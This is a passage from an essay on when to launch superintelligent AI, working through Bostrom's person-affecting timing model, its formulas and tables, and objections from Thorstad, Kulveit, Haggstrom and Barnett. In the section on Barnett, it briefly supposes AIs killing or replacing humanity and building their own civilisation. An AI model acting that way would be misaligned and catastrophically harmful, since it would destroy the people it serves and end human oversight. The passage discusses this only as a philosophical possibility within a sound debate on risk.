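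High background risk also lowers the value of preventing any one danger, because people saved from one catastrophe may soon die in another. If the total risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect about four more centuries, and removing one percentage point of AI risk would add about four years to that. If the total risk were 1% per century, the same reduction would add about a century, and at Ord's natural rate, about 10,000 years.

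Thorstad applies this reasoning to a proposed $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. One of the original estimates of its cost was $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. If the total extinction risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $12,500 and $625,000. If the programme also reduces risk only in the present century, the cost is another five times higher. Ordinary health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

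This is a good objection to claims that a tiny reduction in risk outweighs every other goal, but it does not make delaying AI a mistake. If the background risk after the launch is the same whatever the launch date, a shorter future reduces the loss from extinction through AI and the loss from extinction during the delay by the same proportion, so the comparison between them does not change.

The comparison changes if superintelligent AI would permanently end the other dangers. Humanity would then be in what some philosophers call a time of perils, a dangerous period before a much safer one, and surviving it would be extremely valuable. Thorstad mostly sets this idea aside and argues elsewhere that its supporters have not defended it well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend the idea with their account of rising wealth and safety, and think their latest model avoids Thorstad's criticism of an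 earlier version.

The model used here to estimate the extinction risk added by a delay similarly assumes that everyone is safe after a good launch. If that is too optimistic, AI removes less of the background risk, so a delay adds less risk. But the future at stake is also shorter, so the benefits and harms to people now alive count for more in the decision.

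## What a delay of AI costs people now alive

The strongest current argument against a long delay concerns individual deaths rather than extinction. If superintelligent AI could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, tens of millions of people would lose the chance of a much longer life with every year of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long people now alive should wait for AI to become safer, and the answer is often a few years or less.

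The new paper takes a person-affecting view, so it considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. It therefore addresses a different question from Bostrom's 2003 argument that cutting extinction risk matters far more than speed, though it looks like a reversal of that argument.

### Ordinary deaths and extinction risk

Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That is about 0.75% of the 8.3 billion people alive, some 650 times the cautious natural extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 per year. Multiplying that rate by the world's population gives an average of about 95,000 deaths a year, which is fewer than ordinary causes kill in 14 hours.

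Adding the two percentages does not give an extinction rate. Humanity survives ordinary deaths because more people are born each year than die. If 0.75% were a yearly extinction rate, our species would have a 53% chance of dying out within a century. Extinction would kill the young along with the old, and nobody would be born afterwards.

Adding the two risks makes sense when estimating one person's chance of survival, because either would be fatal. A person-affecting calculation can do the same for everyone alive, but it then counts extinction only as 8.3 billion deaths. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity would be a further loss has to count that loss separately.

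### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which some critics of AI companies use. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die of the disease. It may be worth waiting for a better surgeon, though not for too long.

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

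If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The 97% limit also applies only to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. A patient who would accept a 97% risk if there were no alternative should still wait a year if that would make the operation much safer.

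The two cases also differ morally, because a patient risks only their own life and can refuse, whereas a failed launch would kill people who never agreed to it. Bostrom notes that x could instead stand for the expected share of people who die. By the same arithmetic, it would then be worth killing 97% of people at random to give the other 3% another 1,400 years, which most people would find monstrous.

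### How long to wait

The more useful model lets people choose a launch date. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and p(t) the chance that a launch in year t kills everyone. The average number of years a person has left is then

(1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

The first part is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

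Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ at 1/1,400. Suppose AI risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by 10% a year, which is a continuous rate r of 0.1054. Waiting increases life expectancy until AI risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r) = (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.1054) = 18.6%

In the model, waiting 9.4 years raises life expectancy to about 910 years, from 700 with an immediate launch, even though 21% of people die during the wait. The best delay is only eight months if AI risk starts at 20%, and launching at once is best if it starts at 5%.

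Slow progress in safety can also be a reason to hurry. If AI risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, an immediate launch is best in the model, because too many people would die waiting for a small improvement. If it falls by 90% a year, a delay of 1.7 years is enough. Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for.

The assumed death rate makes waiting look more harmful than it is. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it is more than three times the actual death rate of 0.75%, because most people are young or middle-aged and unlikely to die soon. Putting 0.75% into the same formula raises the best delay from 9.4 years to about 20 when AI risk starts at 50%, and from eight months to about 11 years when it starts at 20%. These calculations are illustrative. The right answers lie somewhere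 between the original and the revised figures, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications. The first is a 3% discount rate, which makes each year of life count for less the later it comes. Most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries ahead, so discounting shrinks it and usually favours a longer wait.

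The second factor is quality of life. If life after the launch is twice as good, people have more reason to get there soon. This effect has a limit, because people also lose more if the launch fails. With a 3% discount rate and AI risk falling by 10% a year, waiting is still best while the risk is above 34%, however good the future might be.

The third is that extra years may be worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom represents this caution by valuing x years of life in proportion to x^0.74, an exponent based on health studies. Without discounting, 1,400 years are then worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times as much.

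The table shows the best delay as each complication joins the previous ones, if AI risk falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | AI risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
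| Extra years also worth less | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

None of these changes produces a delay of many decades in these cases. But launching after the best delay in the model can still be very dangerous. Under the assumptions in the last row, it has about an 18% chance of killing everyone if AI risk started at 20%, and about 21% if it started at 50%.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

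Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Once researchers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, they can test it directly, rather than studying only weaker ones, and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by slower gains as researchers run out of easier problems.

In one scenario, AI risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system becomes available, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. Risk drops by almost half in the first 1.3 years, which is also the best length for a pause if the risk started at 20% or 50%.

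Bostrom sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach the necessary AI capability quickly, then pause before using it fully. Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, AI risk starts at 20%, and safety research during those years would cut that risk by only 5% a year. Under the model, it is then better to skip those five years and pause for 1.3 years at the end.

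The strategy depends on the burst of progress in safety research, and the size of that burst is a guess. It also depends on developers pausing once they have an extremely valuable system and rivals close behind. If they rushed to that point and then failed to pause, they would lose the safety research that a slower approach would have allowed, and would not get the faster research expected during the pause.

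If tests can show how dangerous a system is, adjusting the wait to the results is better than a fixed pause. Bostrom also models a developer who does this, launching sooner after good results and waiting longer after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk.

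Bostrom prefers a pause in which a leading developer uses up its own lead, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. A worldwide ban could last longer than intended, because each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer another delay, while the old and sick kept dying.

A pause of about a year at this late stage is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The model's results count mainly against much longer delays and against slowing down before AI reaches the critical level.

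### Who gains and who bears the risk

Old and young people would prefer different dates for launching AI, and a single best date for everyone hides that conflict. If AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, then in the basic model someone with an average of ten years left to live would want to wait only about four months, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait almost 13 years. These figures are illustrative calculations with Bostrom's formula.

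The model assumes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Until they begin to age, people who already have that death rate lose almost nothing by delaying AI and gain from every improvement in safety, unless they are impatient for a better life.

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not survive a long delay. Populations in poor countries are younger, but people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

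Someone who thinks a person has had a full life by about 70 would favor delay instead, because an early launch mainly endangers people younger than that. Bostrom replies that extra years may seem worthless only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. Even so, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would not give up more than one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

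These arguments assume that the benefits reach everyone. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objects that a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The paper's model has no outcome worse than death, so it leaves out this danger, which could make a failed launch worse for the poor than never launching.

### Medicine without superintelligence

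How much a delay harms people now alive depends on how many of them would die during it, and better medicine could reduce that number. Another reader complains that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* examines this possibility but never estimates how likely it is. If ordinary research, or AI that is not superintelligent, could slow ageing within a few decades, launching a dangerous system would no longer be most people's best hope of a long life.

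Bostrom accepts that the prospect of medicine that slows ageing would justify a longer delay. In one example, people become confident that within five years medicine will slow ageing by 90%. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with about the same risk of dying as they would face in less than ten years at today's death rates.

The multistage model gives less dramatic results. With the burst of safety progress described above and AI risk starting at 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if the death rate immediately falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Also lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% lengthens it to 14.9 years.

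In the discussion, Bostrom calls progress in longevity medicine a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but notes that it has been slow. New treatments also need years of trials before they reach most of the world. These are good reasons not to count on a breakthrough. The same wait applies to treatments that a superintelligence invents, but in the model, death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds.

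Readers also suggested cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom thinks there is some chance that current methods already work, but notes that very few people use them.

### Children, consent and the end of humanity

People care about more than how long and how well they live. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people also want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them. These wishes belong to people now alive, so even a person-affecting view could count them.

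Bostrom argues that people's concerns for their relatives roughly cancel out. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they might accept an earlier one for hers. This is reasonable for relatives who are all alive, but it doesn't cover a young couple who want children in ten years, or people who want humanity to continue after their own deaths.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom also criticises the paper, in *Full speed ahead!*, for not mentioning consent. He thinks developers should need the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked how large a chance of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, rather than answer 20% or 95%.

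Bostrom replied to Kulveit that an analysis can help patients decide about surgery without taking the decision away from them. An analysis can help the public decide about AI in the same way, but nobody has given them that choice. The calculation can show what would maximise people's life expectancy, but not that they want to accept the risks involved, or that a company is entitled to decide for them.

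How much people care about humanity's survival is uncertain. One participant in the discussion cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Another points out that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all those alive stayed happy. Bostrom replies that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. That shows people give the future less weight than the present, though they may still give it some.

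### How much weight should future people have?

Even a modest concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model, assuming that people would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years, and average remaining life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to about 1,008. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the best delay is at least 28 years in every case the reader examined.

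The next table starts from that case and changes one assumption at a time. The basic delay and the 3% discount come from Bostrom, and the 10% sacrifice comes from the reader. The other rows are illustrative calculations.

| Change to the basic model | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 18.6% |
| Add natural extinction at 1 in 87,000 per year | about a day less | 18.6% |
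| Add Ord's rate for all dangers except AI, 1 in 1,450 per year | 5.5 months | 19% |
| Discount future years by 3% | 2.6 years | 15% |
| Halve the death rate through ordinary medicine | 6.6 years | 10% |
| Use today's actual death rate of 0.75% | 11 years | 6% |
| Sacrifice 10% of life expectancy for future people | 11 years | 6% |
| Count only the survival of humanity, at the natural extinction rate | 71 years | 0.01% |

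The natural extinction rate barely affects the person-affecting result, because ordinary deaths are far more common. It matters in the last row only because that row leaves out ordinary deaths. The choice between eight months and 71 years depends on how much people value humanity's future compared with their own lives, which evidence about ancient bottlenecks cannot settle.

Bostrom says in the discussion that he would not endorse the person-affecting view overall, but that it may be part of a more complicated view. That is a good reason to do the calculation. It also means the short delays should not serve as advice to governments until someone has weighed them against the interests of future people.

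### Is the usual case for delay utilitarian?

Matthew Barnett, a writer on the economics of AI, argues that concern for future generations does not support delay as clearly as many people think. The usual case for delay takes Bostrom's 2003 argument that extinction would destroy an enormous future and applies it to AI. Barnett replies that the argument holds for an asteroid, which would leave no civilisation behind, but not necessarily for AI, because AIs that killed or replaced humans might build a large civilisation of their own.

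Utilitarians try to maximise well-being, whoever has it. If the AIs were conscious and had good lives, a utilitarian would have no automatic reason to prefer human descendants. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay relies on a preference for the human species, which is not a utilitarian assumption. He accepts that a utilitarian could still favour delay, for example by arguing that AIs would not be conscious or would cause great suffering, but he thinks supporters of delay seldom argue this.

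Barnett agrees that killing everyone now alive would be terrible, but says that people now alive also lose from a delay. In his example, a ten-year pause cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people would die each year of the pause, or 680 million in total, which is 8.3% of the world's population. The lower AI risk would save only 1% on average. Even a two-year pause with the same benefit would see more people die than it saved, because about 1.7% of the population would die during it.

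By this count, a ten-year pause has to cut AI risk by more than 8.3 percentage points, which is more than 700 times the reduction needed to offset natural extinction risk over the same period. This calculation treats everyone who died during the pause as someone AI would have saved. If AI could save only half of them, the pause would have to cut AI risk by just over four points. A pause that reduced the risk from 20% to 10% would be enough in either case.

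Critics of Barnett's argument reply that nobody has shown that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. People's descendants will share their genes and culture and will probably care about many of the same things, but AIs might not care about those things. Barnett answers that an AI civilisation could also be better. But if both are possible, it is risky to let AI replace humanity before anyone knows which is true, because the decision would be very hard to reverse. This reason to delay does not depend on valuing the human species for its own sake.
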